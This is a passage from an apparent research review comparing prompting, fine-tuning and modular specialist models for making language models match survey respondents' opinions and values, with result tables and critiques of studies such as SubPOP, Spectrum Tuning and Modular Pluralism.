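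These results measure how much information the descriptions contain, not how well an ordinary model can use them. The encoder was only prompted, but the decoder was fine-tuned on tens or hundreds of thousands of ratings. The same description might help much less in a prompt to a model without that fine-tuning.

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested value descriptions without training the model that used them. They used 5% of the OpinionQA data for 22 demographic groups to estimate how strongly each group's answers expressed values such as security or benevolence, then put the resulting profile in the prompt. Compared with naming the group alone, this raised average accuracy in predicting a group's most common answer in three models, from 56.6% to 59.1%, from 51.2% to 55.7%, and from 56.8% to 59.1%. The effect varied by type of group. With the model Phi-4, accuracy rose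 from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups but fell from 60.3% to 57.2% for regional ones. Because the test scored only the most common answer, not the proportion of people giving each answer, it cannot show whether the profiles reduced the collapse and exaggeration found with persona prompts.

### Long lists of values

A complete account of someone's values includes much that is irrelevant to any one question. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested whether models can find the relevant part. They built 288 synthetic users by combining the answers of real World Values Survey respondents with invented style preferences, such as whether responses should be warm or cold, brief or wordy. A model then read a user's profile and chose which of two chatbot responses the user would prefer. The full profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style.

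With the full profile, the best of six models chose correctly at most about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. High accuracy was to be expected there, because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations that a strong model, GPT-4.1, judged perfectly with the relevant statements alone. Still, the result shows that the profile contained the answer, so the drop to 75% came from how the models used the longer text.

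When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models also tended to follow style unless the prompt specified which mattered more. They still did so when the profile had four statements about values and four about style. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points when the prompt included values, but did not help every model. All six models were small or inexpensive and dated from 2025 or earlier. A stronger current model may be better at picking out what matters.

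Ranking the values does not necessarily solve the problem. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which value should generally take priority in every possible pair from a list of 16, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The researchers put each model's own ranking in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and told it always to follow the higher-ranked value in a conflict. The models then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, and the researchers derived a second ranking from those choices. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical, 0 when there is no relationship and −1 when the order is reversed.

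Adding the ranking to the prompt often left the correlation unchanged or lowered it. A few small models improved modestly, while Anthropic's Claude models consistently got worse. Mahajan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a similar prompt improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

This is limited evidence about serving users, because the rankings were the models' own and the experiment did not test whether a model could follow a person's priorities. The correlation also measures only indirectly how well a model followed the ranking. Each choice counted as a win for every value that supported the chosen action, including low-ranked ones, so a model that followed the ranking perfectly could still have produced a different order.

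Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they asked models to express five values at different strengths. The value set most strongly positive largely determined the response. Values the models were told to reject became weaker but seldom reversed, and a mildly positive value could even decline if it was in tension with the strongest one. Prompting for a single clear priority therefore seems much safer than prompting for a precise balance.

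### Scoring one value at a time

One way around this is to stop asking the model to weigh all the values together. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, use a method called few-shot comparative regression, which needs no training and works as follows:

1. The user's priorities become a list of target scores from 0 to 1, such as 1 for care and 0 for authority.
2. For each attribute, a program finds five past scenarios that resemble the new one and already have human-derived scores. The set must include every possible score, so that it also works as a marking guide.
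3. The model reads the attribute's definition, the examples and all the candidate responses. It writes a short reason and scores every response on that attribute.
4. After repeating this for each attribute, a simple formula selects the response whose scores are closest to the targets.

Suppose the model scores one response 0.8 for care and 0.6 for authority, and another 0.6 for care and 0.1 for authority. With targets of 1 for care and 0 for authority, the first response's distance from the targets is √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.63 and the second's is √(0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.41, so the method selects the second. The distance formula determines how much care to sacrifice to avoid an appeal to authority, so the model doesn't have to make that tradeoff.

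Adams and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. One has answers to moral questions, labelled for six values, and the other has chatbot responses labelled for five qualities, including helpfulness and length. The table compares the method with a prompt that describes all the targets in words and asks the model to choose. Choosing at random would score about 50%.

| Dataset | Model size | All targets in one prompt | One attribute at a time |
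|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Response qualities | 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Response qualities | 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The method also beat Kaleido, a model trained specifically to judge how values apply to a situation. Kaleido did only slightly better than chance. But Adams and colleagues did not compare the method with a personalised reward model.

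Most of the benefit seems to come from splitting up the task. Removing the examples lowered the method's performance by only 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points, and adding examples to the single prompt did not consistently help. Separate scores also reduce the influence of the model's own preferences. A model that chooses directly tends to pick the most moral or helpful response even when the targets call for the opposite, but a model that only scores responses can give that response a low score, which the formula then uses to choose.

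The test favours the method in one respect, because Adams and colleagues defined the correct response as the one whose human-derived scores were closest to the targets. The method applies that rule directly, while the single prompt has to get the model to approximate it. The targets were also arbitrary combinations of scores, and real people may not be able to state their priorities as six numbers. The method is slower because it needs a separate request for each attribute, but the scores can then be reused for any number of users with different targets.

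### A group's answers to similar questions

When a model is prompted to match a group's opinions, real answers indicate how the group's views are spread, which a value description does not. The benchmark by Meister and colleagues compares a persona prompt with one that also shows the group's answer percentages on the five most similar questions. It covers political opinions, international surveys and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books.

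The examples significantly improved the match for four of the five models tested in 2024, and for human volunteers who attempted the same task. GPT-3.5 was the exception, and few-shot prompts also did worse than a label in some other survey experiments.

In the book survey, models told to simulate Democrats greatly overestimated their interest in reading. On average, simulated Democrats had a 13% chance of answering that they were "very unlikely" to read a given book, compared with 33% for real Democrats, and a 25% chance of answering "very likely", compared with 12%. Adding example answers shrank these gaps considerably. A model can't tell from the label "Democrat" that it is overestimating interest overall, but it can infer this fairly easily from five sets of real percentages from the same survey.

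The benefit of good information also depends on how the model gives its answer. If a chatbot assigns 95% probability to "B" as its next word, it would answer "B" in about 95 of 100 attempts. If it instead writes "45% would choose B", it is estimating how other people would answer, which researchers call a verbalised distribution. The model can be almost certain to write "45%" without being nearly certain of anything about option B.

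The coin-flip test showed that the two can differ widely. Meister and colleagues also tested a third method, asking the model to write 30 sample answers in a row. For GPT-4, this gave an average total variation distance of 0.278, compared with 0.229 for its stated percentages and 0.550 for its letter probabilities. Some of the error in the samples is unavoidable, since even 30 random draws from the true percentages would be off by about 0.115.

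GPT-4's letter probabilities had some use but were far too confident. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that spreads the probabilities out, reduced the distance to 0.273. It barely helped Llama 3 70B, an open model, whose distance fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares models' stated percentages with their letter probabilities, using World Values Survey data from 66 countries and regions. The stated percentages matched the shape of human opinion more closely, while the letter probabilities reflected what the model would answer. The two can disagree about which option is most likely, so a chatbot that states good percentages for a group may still choose an atypical answer when it plays one member of that group.

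With the better method, stating percentages, GPT-4 had an average distance of 0.204 on the political and book questions, compared with 0.250 for the human volunteers. Beating the volunteers by this margin is still a modest achievement, because people are known to misjudge their political opponents.

### Choosing which examples to show

Examples are usually chosen for their similarity to the question being asked, but a similar question may not reveal what a group cares about. *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also uses information about the group to choose examples. The study defined four American groups by party and by whether people regularly take part in religious activities. Its 544 participants were shown potentially controversial requests and rated the appropriateness of five kinds of response, such as refusing or answering directly.

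Their system calculates two scores for each past scenario. Stability is high when a group's members rate each response similarly, and contrast is high when individual members rate the different responses very differently. Both use variance, with stability given a minus sign so that more agreement means a higher score. In this simplified example, two members of a group rate three responses from 1 to 5:

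| Scenario | First member | Second member | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They share a strong preference | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Neither has a preference | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| They want opposite things | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 1 | −2.67 | 2.67 |

Only the first scenario gives the model much information about the group as a whole. The system combines the two scores with ordinary similarity, using weights fitted separately for each group so that the selected examples best predict that group's ratings.

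To test the results, another 120 people rated responses from GPT-4o on a five-point scale. Each figure is how much higher or lower a group rated the steered responses than the model's normal ones.

| Group | Similarity only | *Spica* |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

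With ordinary retrieval, both Republican groups preferred the unsteered responses on average, even though the examples came from their own members' ratings. *Spica* made the average change positive for every group, but it cut the gain for non-religious Democrats by more than half.

All of these effects are small. The average improvement over ordinary retrieval was about 0.05 points, and no method was significantly better across all the groups. The gain of 0.16 points for non-religious Republicans was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.044), but with four groups tested, one such result could easily be due to chance. With the smaller model Llama 3 8B, the average gain was close to zero.

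It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better retrieval, because the *Spica* prompt showed the model both the best-rated and the worst-rated response to each example, while the ordinary prompt showed only the best. Although many people took part, the design guaranteed only two ratings per group for each scenario, which is very few for judging whether a group agrees. Chen and colleagues make a good case that similarity alone can select the wrong examples, but their evidence for this remedy is weak.

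### Personas from long histories

A long record of someone's answers may not fit in a prompt, and much of it will be irrelevant. A model can instead summarise the record as a persona. SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, does something similar with a user's past choices between chatbot responses.

The source of the record matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues tested personas on the same five sets of questions they had used to test simple labels. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the personas from film reviews, shopping histories and answers to other surveys. For each demographic group, they selected 30 matching personas, had the model estimate the answer percentages with each one, and averaged the estimates.

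Personas from other sources had a lower total variation distance than a single demographic trait in only 4 of 30 comparisons, and by at most 0.014. On the General Social Survey, for example, the distance was 0.151 for the trait alone, 0.163 for personas from shopping histories and 0.169 for personas from film reviews. A person's taste in films is presumably some evidence of their politics, but a model may also invent a detailed character around it.

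Part of the problem was that the system had to infer each person's demographics from their behaviour, so it sometimes used a woman's persona to represent men, or a Democrat's to represent Republicans. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with personas from three surveys where they knew the respondents' real demographics. Assigning personas to groups by these demographics raised the number that beat the single trait from 1 of 12 to 6 of 12. Giving the model the demographics while it wrote the personas had mixed results, and sometimes made it focus on superficial traits.

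Answers from the target survey worked better. Lee and colleagues divided the questions in the General Social Survey, wrote personas from respondents' answers to one part, and predicted the group percentages for the rest. When the model also received the respondents' real demographics, the personas beat the single trait once they drew on at least 40% of the questions. With 80%, they won in all three repetitions:

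| Repetition | Single trait | Personas from 80% of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.131 | 0.111 |
| Second | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| Third | 0.169 | 0.153 |

The advantage was largest for small groups, which is useful because their opinions are the hardest to measure with an ordinary poll.

Real answers may also preserve relationships between a person's opinions that demographics miss. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study from the insurance company AXA, simulated answers to personal finance questions from a European survey of older people. With only demographics, the simulated answers stayed too close to the population average and included fewer wrong answers and "don't know" responses than real people give. Only simulations that included each person's answers to related survey questions reproduced how the financial attitudes interacted.

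The General Social Survey personas reduced the average distance by only about 10%, even though they drew on four-fifths of the questions. Anyone with that many real answers could also use them to train a model, so the low cost of prompting is a weaker argument for it here.

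## Does training on survey data beat prompting at matching a group's answers?

In most direct comparisons, training a model on survey answers has brought it closer to groups' real opinions than prompting has. In the largest comparison, the best prompt recovered a little under half of the gain from training with a large model, but very little with a small one. The models in that comparison date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap may well be smaller today.

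### Training on poll percentages

Suh and colleagues assembled SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions. They trained models on 3,229 questions from Pew polls and tested them on the other 133, which come from the General Social Survey, run by a different organisation. Each question has answer percentages for 22 American groups, which gives about 70,000 pairs of a group and its percentages. They also tested the models on the 500 contentious OpinionQA questions, after excluding the polls behind OpinionQA from the training data.

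Training adjusts the model's probabilities for the answer letters to reduce a measure of error called the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

loss = Σ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i))

As in the distance formulas, p(i) is the group's share for option i and q(i) is the model's probability for it. The training procedure averages this loss over all the pairs. Suppose 60% of a group answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no". With natural logarithms, four possible predictions would have these losses:

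| Predicted yes / no | Loss |
|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0 |
| 30 / 70 | 0.19 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.31 |
| 99 / 1 | 1.18 |

The loss is high when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. If a group splits 60/40, a prediction of 90/10 has a higher loss than one of 30/70, even though only the first gets the majority right. Training on this loss discourages the model from putting nearly all its probability on one option, which is what makes persona prompts so inaccurate.

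Training on percentages worked much better than training on each group's most common answer. With Llama-2-7B, a small open model, prompting gave a Wasserstein distance of 0.173 on OpinionQA. Training on the most common answers reduced it only to 0.163, while training on the percentages reduced it to 0.106.

Suh and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. They mostly worked with base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

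### How much of the gain a prompt recovers

The table gives Wasserstein distances for Llama-3-70B, the largest of the four models tested. Lower is better.

| Method | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Group label and five example answers | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| Best prompt with the label alone | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Two samples of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

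With the uniform guess as the starting point, the share of the trained gain that the best prompt recovered on OpinionQA is

(0.178 − 0.138) / (0.178 − 0.094) = 0.040 / 0.084 = 48%

On the General Social Survey, the share is 0.048 / 0.112, or 43%. The prompt with examples recovered only 14% and 23%.

These shares depend on finding a good prompt. Suh and colleagues tried three ways of naming the group, and telling the model to answer "as if" it belonged to the group gave a distance of 0.209 on OpinionQA, worse than a uniform guess. But the fine-tuned model was still about three times as far from the real answers as a second sample of people would be.

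Prompting recovered much more of the gain in the better models:

| Model | Best prompt, OpinionQA | Fine-tuned, OpinionQA | Share recovered, OpinionQA | Share recovered, General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 11% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 30% | 35% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 48% | 43% |

The fine-tuned models all performed nearly the same, so almost all of the increase came from better prompting. If this trend continued, prompts would recover well over half of the gain from training in today's strongest models. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and a stronger model might also gain more from training.

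A rough comparison suggests that a prompted model from 2025 may already come close to the three smaller fine-tuned models. When Lee and colleagues named one trait of each group, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated percentages had a total variation distance of 0.130 on the OpinionQA poll about gender. Its Wasserstein distance, divided by the length of the scale, can't be larger than that. The three fine-tuned models scored between 0.096 and 0.123 on questions from the same poll, although the two tests probably used different questions and groups.

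The amount of training data needed also depends on the accuracy required. With a random quarter of the data, the three smaller models achieved 72% to 78% of their full improvement. But Suh and colleagues estimate from the trend that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to go from 0.096 to about 0.07.

### New groups and new topics

A poll-trained model would be of little use if it worked only for groups and questions that pollsters had already covered. Suh and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on groups that were missing from its training data:

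| Group | In the training data | Prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Yes | 0.172 | 0.099 |
| Aged 18–29 | No | 0.185 | 0.096 |
| Very conservative | No | 0.208 | 0.107 |
| Buddhist | No | 0.207 | 0.149 |
| Orthodox | No | 0.221 | 0.180 |

Training removed 43% of the avoidable error for new groups on average, compared with 47% for the groups in the training data. (Avoidable error is the distance beyond what two samples of real people would show.) The result for new groups is impressive because the questions were new too, but many of these groups resemble ones in the training data. For example, the training data covers conservatives, which makes very conservative people easier to predict. The benefit was smaller for some of the more distinctive religious groups.

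Results also varied by topic. Among OpinionQA's polls, Llama-2-7B improved least on the one about guns, from 0.191 to 0.145. The training data includes no poll devoted to guns. On trust in science, the model improved from 0.159 to 0.053.

Training could bring a model closer to every group just by teaching it how Americans in general answer polls, even if it ignored the group's name. To test for this, Suh and colleagues put the wrong group in the prompt. If the model uses the name, its answers for college graduates should fit people who didn't finish high school worse than they fit people with some college education. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B showed this pattern across six levels of education, although its training data covered only two. The base model didn't show it. So training improved the model's use of group names, but the test doesn't measure how much of the total gain came from that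 rather than from better knowledge of Americans overall.

### Training on too few groups

The breadth of the training data matters. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned two small models, each on only the five personas it had represented worst. These were all American for Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model. They trained the models on World Values Survey questions unrelated to religion and tested them on a single question about the importance of God in the respondent's life, rated from 1 to 10.

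Bielik improved on all five personas, and its Wasserstein distance fell by 17% on average. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that it learned cultural patterns that carried over from other subjects. But its distance from Chinese personas rose by 50% on average, and it got worse on 20 of the 23. Its five worst personas, all American before training, were all Chinese afterwards. It improved on most Slovak personas, although the training data contained none. The training seems to have pushed answers upward for everyone, which helped in the two countries where many people are religious and hurt in the one where most are not.

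For Qwen, the training failed even on its targets. Four of the five personas got worse, and the average distance rose by about 14%.

Both models learned only the most common answer of each persona, the same approach that gave Llama-2-7B so little benefit in the SubPOP experiments. One test question is also weak evidence about training on surveys in general. The side effects are still a serious concern, because the average change across the other personas was small and not statistically significant, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the damage to the Chinese personas. A persona prompt avoids this risk because it leaves the model unchanged for everyone else.

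### Predicting a group from a few of its answers

Sometimes a researcher has a group's answers to a few questions and wants to predict the rest. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trained a small separate network for this and left the language model itself unchanged. Their method works as follows:

1. The language model converts each question, paired with one of its answer options, into a list of numbers that represents the text. This list is called an embedding.
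2. The training program picks a group at random and splits its questions into two parts. The network sees the group's percentages for the first part but not for the second.
3. The network predicts the hidden percentages, and the program adjusts the network's weights to make the real ones more probable.
4. After many rounds with different groups, the network receives some answers from a new group and predicts the others without further training.

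If x stands for the embeddings, y for the group's percentages and m for the number of known answers, training maximises

Σ log p(y(i) | x(1), …, x(n), y(1), …, y(m)), summed over i from m + 1 to n

Training therefore teaches the network to infer a group's opinions from examples. Zhao and colleagues also designed it so that the order of the examples makes no difference, since order shouldn't matter with survey answers. An ordinary network that reads the examples as a sequence scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower on their 0-to-1 scale.

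They compared the method with several others on OpinionQA and on 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. The language models were Alpaca-7B and the chat version of Llama-2-13B, both now long obsolete. For each new group, the methods had 15 example questions with Alpaca and 20 with Llama. The order of the results is more informative than the exact scores:

- Few-shot prompting, which simply put the examples in the prompt, did worse than giving the model no information about the group.
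- Fine-tuning a separate model for each group on the same examples did better than any prompt.
- Training a separate reward model for each group did worse than fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it fitted the few examples too closely.
- In-context fine-tuning came second on OpinionQA. This method trains the language model itself on prompts that contain a group's example answers, using many different groups, so that it learns to use such prompts. On GlobalOpinionQA, it came second with Llama and third with Alpaca.
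- Group Preference Optimization came first throughout. Its average score was 7.1% above in-context fine-tuning on OpinionQA and 8.4% above the runner-up on GlobalOpinionQA.

The score is one minus the distance, so these percentages make the difference look small. An increase from 0.87 to 0.93, for example, is about 7%, but it nearly halves the distance from the group's real answers.

The comparison favored the network, though, because Zhao and colleagues tested it on new groups but apparently not on new questions, so it had already learned how other groups answered the same questions. In-context fine-tuning had a similar advantage, while the few-shot prompt and the separate models for each group had only the 15 or 20 examples. Knowing how other Americans answered a question helps a lot, because American groups usually differ from each other by much less than a model's typical error. With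 Alpaca's embeddings and 80% of the groups for training, the network's distance on OpinionQA was only 0.054. That is lower than the distance for any model trained on SubPOP, but the SubPOP models had to predict answers to questions they had never seen.

Adding an embedding of the group's name also lowered the network's score in all three tests, in one case from 0.946 to 0.926. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about Hindus or Republicans, but this small network has not, so a new name only adds more numbers to its input. A label is therefore useful when a model has already learned about the group. This method needs some real answers, but it can work for a group that nobody has written about.

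### Why example answers help in some studies and not in others

Few-shot prompting failed in the test by Zhao and colleagues and mostly failed in the SubPOP experiments, but it improved results in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues. The three set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Suh and colleagues | Meister and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Alpaca-7B, Llama-2-13B chat | Four base models, up to Llama-3-70B | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models, Llama-3-70B chat |
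| Examples | 15 or 20 questions | Five similar questions from other polls | Five similar questions |
| Group named in the prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Required answer | One option | Percentages | Percentages or 30 sample answers |
| Effect of the examples | Worse than no information about the group | Worse than the best label in six of eight tests | Better than the label for four of five models |

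The source of the examples does not explain the conflict, because the prompts in all three studies showed the real answer percentages of the group in question.

The examples also contain useful information. The paid participants who attempted the benchmark's task saw the same kind of examples as the models, and their average error in estimating book preferences fell from about 0.28 to 0.24. The models also weren't simply copying answers from near-identical questions. To make copying harder, Meister and colleagues found the ten most similar questions and kept the five whose answer percentages differed most.

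Model ability probably explains part of the difference. Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-13B are much weaker than GPT-4. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, was the only one in the benchmark that did not benefit from the examples. But size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the examples helped the chat version of Llama-3-70B in the benchmark and hurt the base version in the SubPOP experiments.

That leaves the form of the answer as the most likely cause. With the label-only prompt, the SubPOP experiments used the model's probabilities for the answer letters, which a base model produces naturally. The prompt with examples required the model to write percentages in strict JSON format, although it had not been trained to follow instructions. The comparison therefore changed both the information in the prompt and the form of the answer. Suh and colleagues themselves suggest that the required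 format may have worsened the results.

The prompt used by Zhao and colleagues had a different flaw. They showed the model percentages for earlier questions, such as 25%, 35% and 40%, and then told it to select one option. A chatbot that follows this instruction will tend to put nearly all its probability on one letter, even if it has learned from the examples how divided the group is. They also told the model to answer as a member of "this identified demographic group" without identifying the group, so the model couldn't combine the examples with what it had already learned about the group.

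In the benchmark, the models could express disagreement within a group in ordinary text. Stating percentages worked best, but the examples also helped when models wrote 30 sample answers. It seems to matter that the model can express a spread of opinion in a form it handles well.

The choice of example questions may matter too. The examples in the SubPOP experiments came from different polls, sometimes taken years apart. Those in the benchmark could come from the same survey as the new question, so they could correct a general bias, as they did for book preferences. Zhao and colleagues do not appear to have selected examples for their similarity. But similarity can't be the main explanation, because the SubPOP prompts used the most similar questions available and still did poorly.

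In-context fine-tuning supports the idea that the models failed to use the examples properly. After this training, the same two language models, given the same kind of prompt, went from doing worse than with no information to being among the best. But part of that improvement came from learning other groups' answers to the same questions, so better use of the examples doesn't explain all of it. Meister and colleagues varied the form of the answer while keeping the examples the same, but they didn't test small or base models. Until someone does, a poor few-shot result from a small or base model is weak evidence against prompting a modern chatbot with real percentages.

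### Single questions and patterns across questions

Training can make a model more accurate on individual questions without making it better at capturing how answers to different questions are related. For example, if the groups that attach most importance to religion also tend to be the least accepting of divorce, a model could be fairly close to each group on both questions and still miss that connection.

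Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for this with OpinionGPT, a set of LoRA add-ons for the small model Phi-3-mini. Each add-on was trained on Reddit posts by members of one group, such as Germans or conservatives, in forums where people ask that group questions. These posts show how a group's members write, but not what percentage of them hold each opinion. They compared the add-ons with ordinary persona prompts for the same model, using ten groups and 193 World Values Survey questions, and sampled 500 answers to each question.

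On single questions, OpinionGPT was closer to the real answers than the persona prompts were for eight of the ten groups. Both methods improved on the unsteered model for every group except liberals, for whom only OpinionGPT did. Persona prompts produced less disagreement within a group than there was in the survey, and often gave only one answer, while OpinionGPT often produced too much disagreement.

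For the second test, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to the 175 questions with ordered options, then correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups. This gave 15,225 correlations for the real data and for each method. Finally, they measured how closely each method's correlations followed the real ones, with 1 meaning the same pattern and 0 meaning no relationship.

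| | Questions | Broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Real answers shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two halves of the real survey | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The persona prompts did better, but both methods scored far below the 0.999 for two halves of the real survey. On individual questions, the prompts' advantage disappears when measured by the typical gap between a simulated correlation and the real one, which was 0.68 for the prompts and 0.64 for OpinionGPT. On broad topics, the prompts did better by both measures.

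A model that got every group's average answers exactly right would also get the correlations right, but a model with roughly correct averages might not. The correlations depend only on how the groups' averages differ from each other, while the distance on a single question also depends on the overall level. OpinionGPT would therefore do well on distance and badly on correlations if it put every group at about the right level but largely scrambled the differences between them. Williams and colleagues suggest a plausible cause, which is that OpinionGPT has a separate add-on for each group, and these can drift apart in unrelated ways, while persona prompts use the same model for every group.

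Each correlation is based on only ten groups, some of which overlap. Germans in the survey, for example, are also counted as men or women. The test also doesn't show whether an individual's opinions fit together. OpinionGPT learned from Reddit, whereas the models trained on SubPOP use a single set of add-ons and learn from many groups' answers to the same questions. A model like those could plausibly do much better on this test.

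### Training a model to use its prompt

Prompting and training can also work together, because training can improve a model's general ability to use information about people. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spectrum Tuning* that the usual training that turns a base model into a chatbot can damage this ability. They distinguish prompt examples that mostly bring out a skill the model already has, such as translations, from examples that give it new information and require it to update its predictions, such as a stranger's opinions.

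One study compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks that required adapting to a person or to an unfamiliar pattern, the chat version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in only 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. So chatbot training seems to make models worse specifically at adapting to new information about people and patterns, not at using examples in general.

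Spectrum Tuning tries to restore the ability by training a base model on more than 40 data sources, most of which reflect variation between people or random processes. A training sequence might describe a survey and then list one person's answers in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. For the first answer, it has no information about the person, so its best prediction is the distribution of answers in the population. With each further answer, it can adjust its predictions to the individual. This trains the model both to match a population and to use examples.

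Sorensen and colleagues tested the result on data from sources that they had left out of training. In one test, the models read a World Values Survey respondent's earlier answers, up to 21 of them, and predicted the next one:

| Model | Chat version | Base model | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.6% | 41.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 41.6% | 41.7% |

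In another test, the models saw a question from GlobalOpinionQA with a description of the setting and no examples. The table shows how far their answer probabilities were from the real percentages, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower is better:

| Model | Chat version | Base model | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.270 | 0.094 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.274 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
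| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.163 | 0.108 | 0.091 |

Most of the apparent benefit of Spectrum Tuning comes from avoiding the chat version of each model. Measured against the chat version, the base model with the same prompt recovers 91% of the trained gain for Gemma, 76% for Llama and all of it for Qwen. Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about the same in 10 and worse in one. It also made the models easier to use by raising the share of probability they gave to valid answers from about half to more than 90%. The test ignored the probability given to invalid answers, but in actual use it would lead to useless output.

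The second table probably exaggerates the damage from chatbot training because it relies on the probabilities the model assigns to answers. Chatbots' stated percentages are usually more accurate, but Sorensen and colleagues did not ask for them in this test. This problem affects the accuracy figures in the first table less, because they depend only on which answer the model ranks first, not on how confident it is. Those figures suggest real but small damage of about two percentage points for Gemma and Llama and half a point for Qwen.

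The chat versions also have advantages. Gemma's chat version predicted which chatbot response a person would prefer with 44.6% accuracy, against 38.6% for the Spectrum-tuned version. On general tests of ability, Spectrum-tuned models perform about as well as base models and usually worse than chat models. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the goals of holding ordinary conversations and representing a range of people may conflict so deeply that developers will need a separate model for each, and will have to choose between the models for each task or combine them.

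## Does a set of specialised models beat one well-prompted model?

The best-known set of specialised models beat a single prompted model in the paper that introduced it, but mostly lost to one on a later health benchmark that used nearly the same measures. Its most consistent advantage is in matching the proportions of answers in a population, which seems to come more from averaging several answers than from training the specialists. Newer systems that skip this training do better, and one of them slightly beats a simple prompt.

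### How Modular Pluralism works

Suh and colleagues trained models on polls to learn what percentage of each group gives each answer, while the specialists in *Modular Pluralism* learn from what communities write. *Modular Pluralism* starts with six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chatbot model, and uses LoRA to train each copy on a different collection of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning texts from either news outlets or social media. These "community models" are trained only to predict the next word in those texts. They can pick up a community's concerns and arguments this way, but they aren't trained on poll results.

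A larger main model writes the final answer. Its weights stay the same, so it can be a commercial model. For each question, the community models write comments, and the main model uses them in one of three ways:

1. For Overton pluralism, it reads all six comments and summarises them in one response.
2. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested value or group, then answers with that comment in its prompt.
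3. For distributional pluralism, it answers the question six times, each time with a different comment in its prompt, and the system averages the six sets of answer probabilities.

If d(i) is the main model's answer distribution after reading comment i, and w(i) is the weight of that community, the final distribution is

d = Σ w(i) d(i), where the weights add up to 1

Suppose there are three comments, and the main model gives "yes" a probability of 80% after the first, 60% after the second and 10% after the third. With equal weights, the final probability is the average, 50%. The weights could reflect the size of each community, but the experiments kept them equal. The main model produces every probability, and the community models influence it only through their comments.

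A routed mixture is simpler. The main model uses short descriptions of the community models to pick the one that seems most suitable for the question, then answers with the help of its comment. The steerable mode also uses a single comment, but the main model chooses it after reading all six. Papers in this area call the routed version "mixture of experts", which is also the name of a common design for large language models. In that design, the experts are blocks of weights inside one network, and a trained selector sends each piece of text through a few of them. The blocks are trained together with the rest of the network, and nobody assigns them to communities.

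### The original results

The researchers compared the system with a main model given no special instruction, the same model with a prompt, and a routed mixture. For open-ended responses, the prompt was one sentence asking for "diverse values and perspectives". In the survey tests, it named the group or country. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT they used:

| Test | No instruction | Prompt | Routing | Modular Pluralism |
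|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a value supports or opposes an action | 60.0% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| Predicting a US group's most common answer | 53.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
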